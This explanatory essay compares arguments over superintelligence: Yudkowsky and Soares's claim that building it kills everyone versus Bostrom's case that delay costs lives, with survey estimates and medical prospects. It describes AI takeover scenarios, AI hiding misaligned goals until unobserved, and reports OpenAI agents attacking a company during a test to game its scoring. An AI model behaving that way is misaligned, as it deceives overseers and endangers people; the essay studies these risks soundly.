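# Whether building advanced AI or forgoing it costs more lives, and whether future people count

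## Two ways for everyone to die

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build it, and supporters and opponents of building it both appeal to the lives at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a 2026 working paper on when, if ever, to build it, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote, "One could equally maintain that if nobody builds it, everyone dies."

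Yudkowsky and Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?*, they spent decades on research, came to believe that it would be too little, too late, and began warning the public instead. They argue that developers on the present path to superintelligence do not know how to give such a system the aims they intend, and could not stop it once it had other aims. They mean their book's title literally. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die", a passage that Human Progress (2023) quoted as the work of an alarmist. He and Soares want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their book became a bestseller. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, recommended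 it, but many reviewers did not.

Bostrom was an unlikely person to write the reply, because he had done as much as anyone to make human extinction a subject of academic study. Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician who writes about the dangers of AI and counts Bostrom among his main influences, says in *Full speed ahead!* that the paper came as "a bit of a shock". Bostrom does not deny that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he answers that some 170,000 people already die each day, and that superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

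Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a national emergency in the first days of December 2026. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he will try again in January, with a Senate majority behind him, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The Trump administration wants fewer barriers to AI development and has ruled out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. OpenAI, a leading AI company, wrote on 30 November that it would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control of the future by building it, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

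### What "everyone dies" means in each claim

"Everyone dies" is true of a village when a flood wipes it out, and of any village over a hundred years or so. After a hundred ordinary years, though, the villagers' grandchildren are living in the houses that a flood would have left empty.

Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind something like the flood, in which everyone alive dies at about the same time and nobody is born afterwards. *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes one way this could happen. An AI releases biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone unnoticed, and then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who is sceptical of such scenarios, quotes the passage in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker 2026). He took his title from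 Tom Lehrer's 1959 song about nuclear war. The song's refrain, "We will all go together when we go", describes how the flood differs from the ordinary village, where people die at different times.

When Bostrom says that everyone dies if nobody builds superintelligence, he means that the people now alive will die separately, of age, illness or accident, and descendants will take their places. His claim also needs an unstated time limit. If people waited sixty years and then built superintelligence safely, most of today's adults would already have died. "If nobody builds it" therefore has to mean "if nobody builds it in time for the people now alive". This matters in practice because Yudkowsky and Soares do not seem to want to forgo superintelligence for ever. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet appear to favour building it eventually, after a very long delay.

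The headline of the science writer Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* uses both senses. "We're all going to die" is true in Bostrom's sense, while "but not from AI" denies what Yudkowsky and Soares assert. Ball regards extinction by AI as a story that the industry itself has imposed on the public.

The outcomes differ in whether the people now alive live out a normal lifespan or die sooner, and in whether later generations follow them.

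| | Later generations come | No later generations come |
|---|---|---|
| **People now alive die within a normal lifespan, or sooner** | *The ordinary human future.* People die one by one, and their descendants carry on. | *Extinction by AI.* Everyone dies at about the same time, and nobody follows. |
| **People now alive live far beyond a normal lifespan** | *Successful AI.* Medicine defeats ageing and most disease, and new people still arrive. | *Long lives without successors.* The people now alive live for centuries, and nobody joins them. |

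Both claims describe outcomes in the upper row. Bostrom means the ordinary human future when he says everyone dies, while Yudkowsky and Soares mean extinction by AI. The rows differ in when people die, not whether they die, because even successful AI would make nobody immortal. Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold each person's yearly risk of death at about that of a healthy 20-year-old, and healthy 20-year-olds do sometimes die, mostly from accidents and other external causes.

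Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky and Soares forecast a world where people live long lives but have no descendants. This case is useful because successful AI would bring both long lives and descendants, while extinction by AI would rule out both. Someone who prefers successful AI may be thinking of the people now alive, the people who would come later, or both, and one has to imagine long lives without descendants to find out which.

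The table is coarse. It puts a six-year-old girl who dies in an AI catastrophe in the same row as a ninety-year-old man who dies in his sleep, though she loses decades more of life. People might also lose control of their future to AI systems but go on living and having children, which is the kind of outcome OpenAI's statement is about. That outcome belongs somewhere in the left-hand column, though many would still call it a disaster.

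In the table, a "later generation" means human beings. Häggström mentions "AI successionists", who favour replacing the human race with AIs and might count a planet of thriving machines as humanity's successors. Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, debated a commentator named Prakash Narayanan, who put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero" but allowed a 5% chance that by then people will have discarded every human body for a silicon substrate. Whether that 5% counts as doom depends on whether the people concerned survive the change.

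### Basic terms

*Superintelligence* means AI that would outperform the best accountant, the best chemist and the best general at their whole jobs. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify, because it beats accountants only at long division. AI that only roughly matches the best humans is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Bostrom declines to define either term precisely because, he says, his argument does not depend on where the line is drawn.

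American politicians use the word "superintelligence" more loosely. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* summarizes the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It applies the word to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would include AGI. President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, a habit that Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* calls inane.

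An AI is *aligned* if it pursues what its makers or humanity intend, and *misaligned* if it pursues something else. If a shop manager pays staff a bonus for each new loyalty card, they may sign up every customer twice, even though they know that isn't what the manager wanted, because they are after the bonus. A misaligned superintelligence might likewise fully understand its makers' wishes and still work towards something else. An AI could also be aligned with its makers but not with humanity, if it served its makers faithfully and everyone else badly.

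*Existing people* are alive at the time of a decision. *Future people* are not yet alive, and whether they ever live may depend on the decision. If a couple with a four-year-old daughter are considering a second child, the daughter is an existing person and the second child is a future person, who will never live if the couple decide against it.

On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better or worse only by being better or worse for someone. If the couple stop at one, the daughter may miss having a playmate, and that counts. The second child misses nothing, because nobody is there to do the missing. On an *impersonal view*, the good lives that an outcome contains count in its favour, whoever lives them and whether or not they would otherwise have existed. The happy years that the second child would have had are then a reason for having it, and the couple can weigh that reason against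 the others: their sleep, their money, the size of the flat. The impersonal view does not leave existing people out. It adds others to them. (Many people would treat a miserable child differently from a happy one here, a pattern that philosophers call the procreation asymmetry.)

Some person-affecting views count both existing people and future people who will exist whatever anyone decides. Bostrom's version counts only existing people, as his subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, indicates. On his version, all that matters in the table is what happens to people now alive, meaning which row they are in and how soon within it they die. The columns also matter on an impersonal view.

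Bostrom adopts the person-affecting standard for one paper and leaves the impersonal analysis to later work. Under the forum version, *optimal timing for superintelligence*, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom says the standard may be one component of a more plausible and more complex view, and is worth isolating to see what it implies. Häggström calls the exclusive attention to people alive today "very uncharacteristic", given how much of Bostrom's earlier work is about people in the far future.

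### The word "doomer"

Critics call people who fear that AI will kill everyone "doomers". The word is older than this dispute. People on internet forums about the exhaustion of the world's oil were using it by 2008. A commentary in China Daily (2026) is typical of its use as a reproach, claiming that "AI doomers" leap from a few odd incidents with chatbots to the end of humanity and do not seem to understand how the software works. Bostrom puts the word in quotation marks. Some people who have this fear accept the word, including Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates* and writes of "the doomer scenario".

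The term "AI doomer" covers people who disagree a good deal. An explainer, *What is an "AI doomer"?*, describes two groups. The first thinks extinction by AI is plausible enough that preventing it is worth some sacrifice, and the second thinks it is highly probable. Many AI researchers and heads of AI companies belong to the first group, while Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI belong to the second. People in both groups can support the same law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes two supporters of the bill who work in the industry. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path.

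P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes catastrophe. Common Dreams reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Pinker cites two estimates by the blogger Scott Alexander, one in five and one in three. Alexander gave the higher one in an essay on why he is "not as much of a doomer". Such estimates do not always refer to the same event. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Wennerberg also quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whose estimate of perhaps 20% covers only the coming year but includes a much wider range of misfortunes, such as enslavement and the collateral damage of major wars.

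This vagueness is one of several complaints in *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The writer had taken the word to mean someone with a P(doom) above about 80%, but asked people at a party and found that others drew the line elsewhere. If the word meant anyone who sees a real danger, it would describe most Americans. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, cites a poll in which about two in three saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

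The post's main objection, though, is that the label turns a belief into an identity. "I am a doomer" is harder to take back than "Given the evidence, I believe this", and it invites everyone else to form an opposing camp. Most people called doomers did not choose the label, which also unfortunately echoes "OK boomer". The author concedes that not everyone means it unkindly and that a short word is useful, and suggests "AI pessimist" as a plainer term. *Stop talking about p(doom)* partly blames worried people themselves for identifying with a number that outsiders find easy to mock.

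Häggström calls the word a "very unfortunate terminological invention". He is angrier about the portrait that came with it, which he calls a strawman, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei complained of sensationalist social media accounts and of language that sounds like religion or science fiction. But Amodei calls the AI he expects to build "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Häggström asks how anyone could discuss that without sounding like a science fiction fan.

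## The argument that building superintelligence would kill everyone

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* leaves out a condition. Yudkowsky and Soares mean anyone who builds superintelligence, in the words of *Book Review*, a long notice on the forum LessWrong, "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". They accept that an aligned superintelligence could do enormous good, cures included. Their argument has five premises:

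1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Present methods grow AI systems rather than design them, so developers do not choose the systems' goals.
3. The goals that emerge would not include human welfare.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would win a conflict with humanity.
5. Humans would then die as a side effect of its plans.

The conclusion needs all five. Yudkowsky was confident of it well before the book. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). Sympathetic readers have been less sure. The LessWrong reviewer would put "probably" before "dies" but otherwise agrees. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* calls the first two parts of the book the best explanation of misalignment for a general audience, but finds its thesis unpersuasive because Yudkowsky and Soares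 leave crucial counterarguments unanswered.

### How a machine gets its goals

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why intelligence should stop at the human level. A brain has to fit inside a skull, runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb and takes twenty years to educate. A computer can fill a warehouse, and its owners can copy a trained program a thousand times within hours. Few researchers rule out AGI, the step before superintelligence. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 of them in early October 2026, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, only 3.9% thought AGI impossible. Just over half thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The need for a breakthrough is a better objection to the companies' timetables than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who set no date. It could still matter to their argument, because a breakthrough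 might replace the methods they object to.

In rough outline, developers using those methods start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. A training program feeds it text, measures how far each guess at the next word is from the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After trillions of words, the network writes fluently. Further training then strengthens whatever produces answers that people or automated tests rate highly. Nobody writes a goal into the system at any stage. Engineers can inspect every number, but they cannot yet tell from the numbers what the system is aiming at.

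However, people can influence how something they grow turns out. Breeders didn't design the Labrador retriever gene by gene, but most families would trust one around a toddler. AI developers have more control than dog breeders because they choose the training text, watch the system in thousands of artificial situations, and retrain it if they dislike what they see.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this selects for good behaviour in training, which many different goals could produce. A shop assistant who is honest and one who has noticed the security camera behave alike until the camera breaks. A superintelligence would have options that no test had offered it, and only then would its makers discover which goal they had grown. (A Labrador never gets the option of running the household.)

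AI agents exceeded their authority several times in 2026. In the most notorious case, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked another company during a test. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that they did so mainly to find out how the test scored them and outwit it. This is good evidence that developers do not fully choose what their systems pursue, but little evidence that a system would pursue anything incompatible with human survival, or could achieve it.

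Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution to argue that the goals would leave people out. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, and it produced a liking for sweetness, which led them to ripe fruit. Their descendants invented artificial sweeteners and contraception. Training might similarly leave an AI with preferences that served the developers' target while the AI was weak but stopped serving it once the AI could remake its surroundings. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* attributes to the book the further claim that goals given in training will not remain the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. Huntington's (2026) review for fellow family physicians, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the result as the "total replacement" of human ideals.

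The comparison with human evolution clearly shows that a selection process can miss its target, as our taste for ice cream illustrates, but it is weaker evidence about how large the miss will be. People pursue many things besides having descendants, but most still love their children. A system trained on an enormous amount of human writing might likewise acquire some regard for people, among many other things.

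A commenter on Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thinks even this much is unlikely. The commenter argues that many things would have to go right for an AI to care about humans and keep caring once it became superintelligent, and that if they had gone right, the AI would not have taken over. A goal that captured people only approximately would not be reassuring either, because the commenter imagines it could lead an AI to fill its world with crude simulations of humans saying "amazing work" around the clock.

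### Whether it would win

Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but do not claim to know how it would go. Similarly, anyone playing Stockfish, a free chess program stronger than any human player, can be sure of losing without knowing which move will beat them. Geoffrey Hinton, quoted in International Business Times, thinks that a system smarter than people could cause "complete chaos just by talking to people", design viruses and mount devastating cyberattacks. A conflict might not be necessary. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks to society, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people already delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and will hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy.

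But the comparison with chess overstates the advantage of greater ability, because both sides in chess start with the same pieces. A strong human who starts a queen ahead will usually beat Stockfish, and humanity would start with control of the armies, the power stations and the AI's off switch. Whether that would be enough depends partly on how quickly AI improves. If each generation of systems is only slightly more capable than the last, people may see AIs try and fail to seize power before one succeeds, and they may have trustworthy AIs of nearly equal ability to help them.

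Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from the summer of 2026, expected early disasters to frighten governments into protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The 80,000 Hours presenter who interviewed Soares for five hours was more worried after reading the book, but the resulting video also presents a case that humanity can cope, as it has so far with nuclear weapons on high alert.

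AI could speed up its own development. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine can already propose and test changes to themselves, including some that make further changes easier. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cautions that results like these do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

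In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that the book contains "premises that aren't fully explained". *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a disappointed reply to her review, welcomes arguments over details "from scaling laws to neuron speeds" but values critics who keep the big picture in view. The speed of AI progress is a natural place to ask for more explanation, but Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer that does not depend on a sudden leap. They argue that however slowly AI improves, there will be a last system too weak to defeat humanity and a first one strong enough. Engineers can learn only from the weak systems, and they have to get the strong one right on the first try.

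This is a serious difficulty, but engineers face it too when they have to get the first crewed flight of a new rocket right. They do it by making the last uncrewed flight as similar as they can. Nobody knows how similar the last safe AI would be to the first dangerous one, so on this premise Yudkowsky and Soares make a better case for alarm than for certainty that everyone would die.

### Whether everyone would die

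An AI that defeated humanity could kill everyone without hating them, much as a contractor pouring the foundations of a car park kills ants. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use matter and energy on a scale that would leave the Earth uninhabitable, and to have no use for the people living there. A footnote to the online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* suggests that it might also have a practical reason to get rid of people early, since they are "clever antagonists" who might build a rival AI if left alone.

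Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, replied in a comment on that essay that a takeover might well involve billions of deaths, but the chance of that was "more like a 50% than a 99%". He thinks sparing people would require so little of a superintelligence that even a slight preference for doing so might save them.

Ryan Greenblatt develops this idea in the Redwood Research notes, which he calls low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an AI with all the power and no reason at all to keep people alive would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. It might boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. But keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month. In the long run, the AI might give up well under a billionth of the resources it could reach, and probably less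 than a billionth even if it left the Earth intact. If it scanned people's brains and ran them as software, it might give up only a trillionth.

Greenblatt thinks it about 85% likely that an AI would have at least a small reason to spare humans. It might have acquired some regard for them in training. It might also expect a reward from others who have that regard, such as aliens it meets later, or distant beings it will never meet but whose choices it believes are linked to its own (philosophers call this acausal trade). The reader who imagined the simulated admirers put the combined probability of these reasons at no more than 10 to 15%. Whether one expects everyone to die or many people to die depends almost entirely on which estimate one accepts, and no experiment has yet narrowed the gap between them.

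The AI might also fail to act on a small reason. It might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters a great deal to it. Several AIs might be in an industrial race, each with too much to lose by pausing. Or the AI might never get round to acting on the reason, as people and firms seldom get round to their easiest and least important tasks. Greenblatt puts the chance of some such failure at 15 to 20%.

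An AI's slight regard for people would not protect those who stood in the way of its takeover either. A weaker AI could be more dangerous here than a stronger one, because it would be less sure of winning and might need to kill more people to secure its position. Greenblatt guesses that, if industrial expansion did not kill everyone, the takeover would kill about a quarter of humanity on average. He thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want people dead, but he does not dismiss the possibility.

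He estimates a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, 4% from a wish to kill people or do something equivalent to them, and 5% from the takeover, and he rounds the total to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The expected death toll is therefore about half of those alive.

He uses some of these words unusually. "Death" includes an AI rewiring someone into a very different person against their will, and "extinction" includes any extinction the takeover causes within 300 years. He acknowledges that the figures are guesses, but he shows where each comes from, so anyone who disagrees with one can change it and redo the calculation.

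### Takeover, extinction and the number killed

Three quantities are easy to confuse: the chance that AI takes over, the chance that everyone dies if it does, and the share of people it would kill on average. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon. The headline mentions extinction, but this is a claim about takeover. Christiano could believe it and still think that at least half of such takeovers would leave most people alive.

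Suppose, for illustration, that somebody builds a superintelligence, that there is a 60% chance its goals seriously conflict with its makers', and that an AI with such goals has a 50% chance of seizing power. The rest of the calculation uses Greenblatt's figures.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of takeover | 0.60 × 0.50 | 30% |
| Chance that everyone dies | 0.30 × 0.25 | 7.5% |
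| Expected share of people killed | 0.30 × 0.50 | 15% |

Fifteen per cent of the roughly eight billion people now alive is 1.2 billion. This figure is an average over very different outcomes, most of which involve no takeover. Somebody with exactly these beliefs could truthfully give their P(doom) as 30%, 15% or 7.5%.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that takeover means death for everyone, both of the lower figures rise to 30%. Greenblatt thinks disagreements of this size should not much affect what people do, since humanity would lose control of its future either way. That is reasonable for someone mainly concerned with the long-run future, but the expected number of deaths doubles if only people now alive count.

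The illustrative 30% chance of takeover is far lower than Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk to be, but some of their defenders think 30% would be high enough to reject racing to build superintelligence. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues against the philosopher William MacAskill that racing turns out well only if a series of reassuring claims are all true. According to the reply, it is hard to be more than 90% confident that they all are, and anyone who is not that confident must accept at least a 10% chance of ruin.

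MacAskill replied that the book does not argue for a 10% chance of ruin, and that he had not been arguing against that claim. He wrote that someone could believe both that the chance is 10% and that only a worldwide moratorium would reduce it, but that he knew of nobody who did. He wants to try many safety measures at once, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are the ones relying on a single approach.

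MacAskill is right about what the book says. A 10% chance that everyone dies may be an excellent reason not to build something, but people who accept that estimate still need to know what they would give up by waiting. If death is nearly certain, they hardly need to ask. The strength of the premises therefore matters even to readers who would find a much weaker version of the argument frightening.

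### What the estimates count as doom

Individual estimates of P(doom) refer to different events and rest on different deadlines and assumptions. International Business Times reports that Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody knows how to estimate it. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* cites two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% and gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the safety nonprofit Palisade Research that the chance was at least 10%, which he called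 "ridiculously high".

These views come from people who chose to speak. Irving also took part in Palisade's project. Palisade filmed 22 interviews for it and has released 12 so far. According to SMARTmania, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that safety staff are over-represented.

AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026. It had asked the questions in December 2024, more than 18 months earlier, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and after removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses.

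Its main question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives this wording for the 2023 round, and AI Impacts keeps its questions almost unchanged between rounds.

Other pollsters have asked about other events. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel of experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* describes a poll by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet of 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries. More than 270 experts contributed to an assessment by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

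| Poll | What counted as doom | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, reported by Portfolio | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median expert 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Svenska Dagbladet, reported by Omni | Extinction, or a comparable permanent and severe loss of human control over the future | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80% |
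| MIT AI Risk Initiative, reported by NDTV | More than a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% without further safeguards |

The table gives 10% three times, but it means something different each time. In the AI Impacts survey, it includes futures in which AI takes control and nobody dies. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes those futures but includes a disaster that seven billion people survive. The MIT definition could include a computer failure that killed nobody, if it was expensive enough.

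None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. AI Impacts asked about extinction and disempowerment together, so a researcher who answered 10% must put the chance of extinction alone at 10% or less, perhaps much less. The figures also do not directly test Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. A researcher might answer 10% because they think superintelligence would probably be harmless, or because they think nobody will manage to build it. The institute's rapid scenario comes closest to testing the claim, because in it AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe far below what the book would suggest.

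Sceptics suspect that the people who fill in such surveys are the ones who are already worried. That can happen. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's average answer to an adapted version of the AI Impacts question was 50.5% before anyone had spoken. According to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts took precautions against this by paying respondents and mentioning only "the future of AI progress" in its 2023 invitation. In that round, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer, 5%, as everyone else. These checks make it hard to attribute the result to a few worried respondents.

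Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about an earlier round of the survey, cites critics who think speculation about these risks distracts from discrimination, invasions of privacy and harm to workers. The surveyed researchers still seem to worry about nearer problems. In the latest round, 83% said AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

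A better reason for caution is that the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, the researchers gave a median of 2042. Asked the same about automating every occupation, they gave 2098. The two dates should be close, and AI Impacts cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If wording can shift a date that far, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of catastrophe deserves little weight. AI Impacts offers the figures as rough guesses and thinks they are mainly useful for correcting the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

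## The argument that not building it costs lives

The argument rests on three claims: about 170,000 people die each day, an aligned superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, including those from ageing, and nothing else will do so in time for most people now alive. If all three are true, each year of delay means the deaths of people who could have been saved, and anyone who asks for a delay has to justify it. Because the argument assumes the superintelligence will be aligned, it is not enough to determine how much risk is worth taking.

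At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is close to the United Nations' estimate. Better medicine would not prevent all of these deaths. The World Health Organization attributes about 4.4 million a year, or one in fourteen, to injuries and violence. Disease causes nearly all the rest, and most of these diseases become more likely with age.

### From the dragon to the manifesto

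"The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", which Bostrom published in 2005, represents ageing as a dragon that eats thousands of people every day. The kingdom is so used to this that it runs trains to deliver the victims, and learned people argue that being eaten is part of a dignified life. Engineers eventually kill the dragon with a missile, and the king is distraught that they did not start building it years earlier.

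The fable makes delay look inexcusable partly because the missile is fairly safe. The tests continue after one missile hits a hospital and kills hundreds of people, but no failure could have wiped out the kingdom, whereas superintelligence might wipe out humanity.

Bostrom applied the point to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group, he wrote that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people alive today may die within the century and advanced technology may save them. In the same chapter, he judged that faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad from the impersonal perspective. His 2026 paper therefore develops an argument he had made long before but had not made central to his work.

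According to the reading-group notes, however, existing people should start to fear catastrophe again once some other technology offers even a modest chance of a greatly extended life, because they would then have much more to lose.

The investor Marc Andreessen left out such qualifications in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign against technology. His conclusion would follow easily if AI could not kill anyone, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it could.

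Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) explained more fully how AI might save people. He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, which he thought might double the human lifespan to about 150 years. In August 2026 he wrote on X that curing most human disease would be possible in roughly five to ten years.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has used the argument against a pause in AI development. He thinks advocates of a pause treat the deaths it would cause as negligible compared with the huge number of people who might live in the future. He accepts that his case for going faster depends largely on the risk from AI being low.

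### Whether medicine could defeat ageing

To live for centuries, people would need treatments for ageing itself, not only cures for individual diseases. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years, so a woman who survives cancer at eighty may soon develop heart disease or dementia. Jay Olshansky, Bruce Carnes and Christine Cassel calculated in 1990 that eliminating every form of cancer would add only about three years to life expectancy in the United States.

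Bostrom expects superintelligence to develop treatments for ageing. He imagines doctors regrowing neurons destroyed by Alzheimer's disease and restoring worn joints and clogged arteries to their youthful condition. Nothing known about biology rules this out. Naked mole-rats seem to become little more likely to die as they get older, and researchers can already slow ageing in mice. In 2025, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Biology of Ageing reported that two existing drugs, rapamycin and trametinib, together lengthened the lives of mice by about 30%, but nobody has a comparable result for people.

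AI has begun to contribute to drug discovery, though mostly for particular diseases. Insilico Medicine used it both to choose a target protein and to design rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial that the company and its collaborators published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average than when they started, while those on the placebo lost 20 millilitres. The result is promising, but these groups had fewer than twenty patients each, and confirming it would take a much larger trial.

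A 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues found that 80 to 90% of drugs from companies that specialize in AI had passed the first stage of human trials, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. About 40% had passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, but it is based on only ten drugs. If the pattern holds, AI has so far been better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will work in patients.

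These results are weak evidence about superintelligence. Drugs spend years in trials, so the results reflect older design software, and even current systems are far from what Bostrom has in mind. The claim that superintelligence could end ageing rests mainly on the absence of any known obstacle and the expectation that something much cleverer than people would find a way. Those are reasonable grounds for thinking it possible, but they give little basis for predicting when it would happen.

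### How quickly cures would reach people

Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines have to go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach a large share of the world. Yet in his simple models, mortality drops as soon as somebody successfully launches superintelligence. The first drug a superintelligence designed would face the same regulators and need the same kinds of factories. The superintelligence might design shorter trials and build the factories faster, but testing the drug would still require giving it to people and waiting for the results.

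In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei accepts that experiments and trials limit what intelligence can achieve, but thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly. A treatment with a large effect would be easier to test. Suppose a trial enrolls 2,000 people in their late eighties, about a tenth of whom would ordinarily die within a year, and gives half of them a treatment that halves that risk. After a year, about 50 of the treated people and 100 of the others will have died, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

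Nobody could learn in a year whether the same treatment would keep a thirty-year-old healthy for a century, but it would not need to work for that long. If it gave her twenty extra years, researchers would have that much longer to develop the next treatment. Life-extension enthusiasts call the point at which treatments arrive faster than people age "longevity escape velocity".

Getting treatments to everyone may be harder than discovering them. Countries began vaccinating people against COVID-19 less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, but a year into the campaign, fewer than a tenth of people in low-income countries had received a dose. Nearly five million children under five still die each year. Many die from pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which doctors already know how to treat, so a clinic stocked with medicine matters more for these children than a new discovery.

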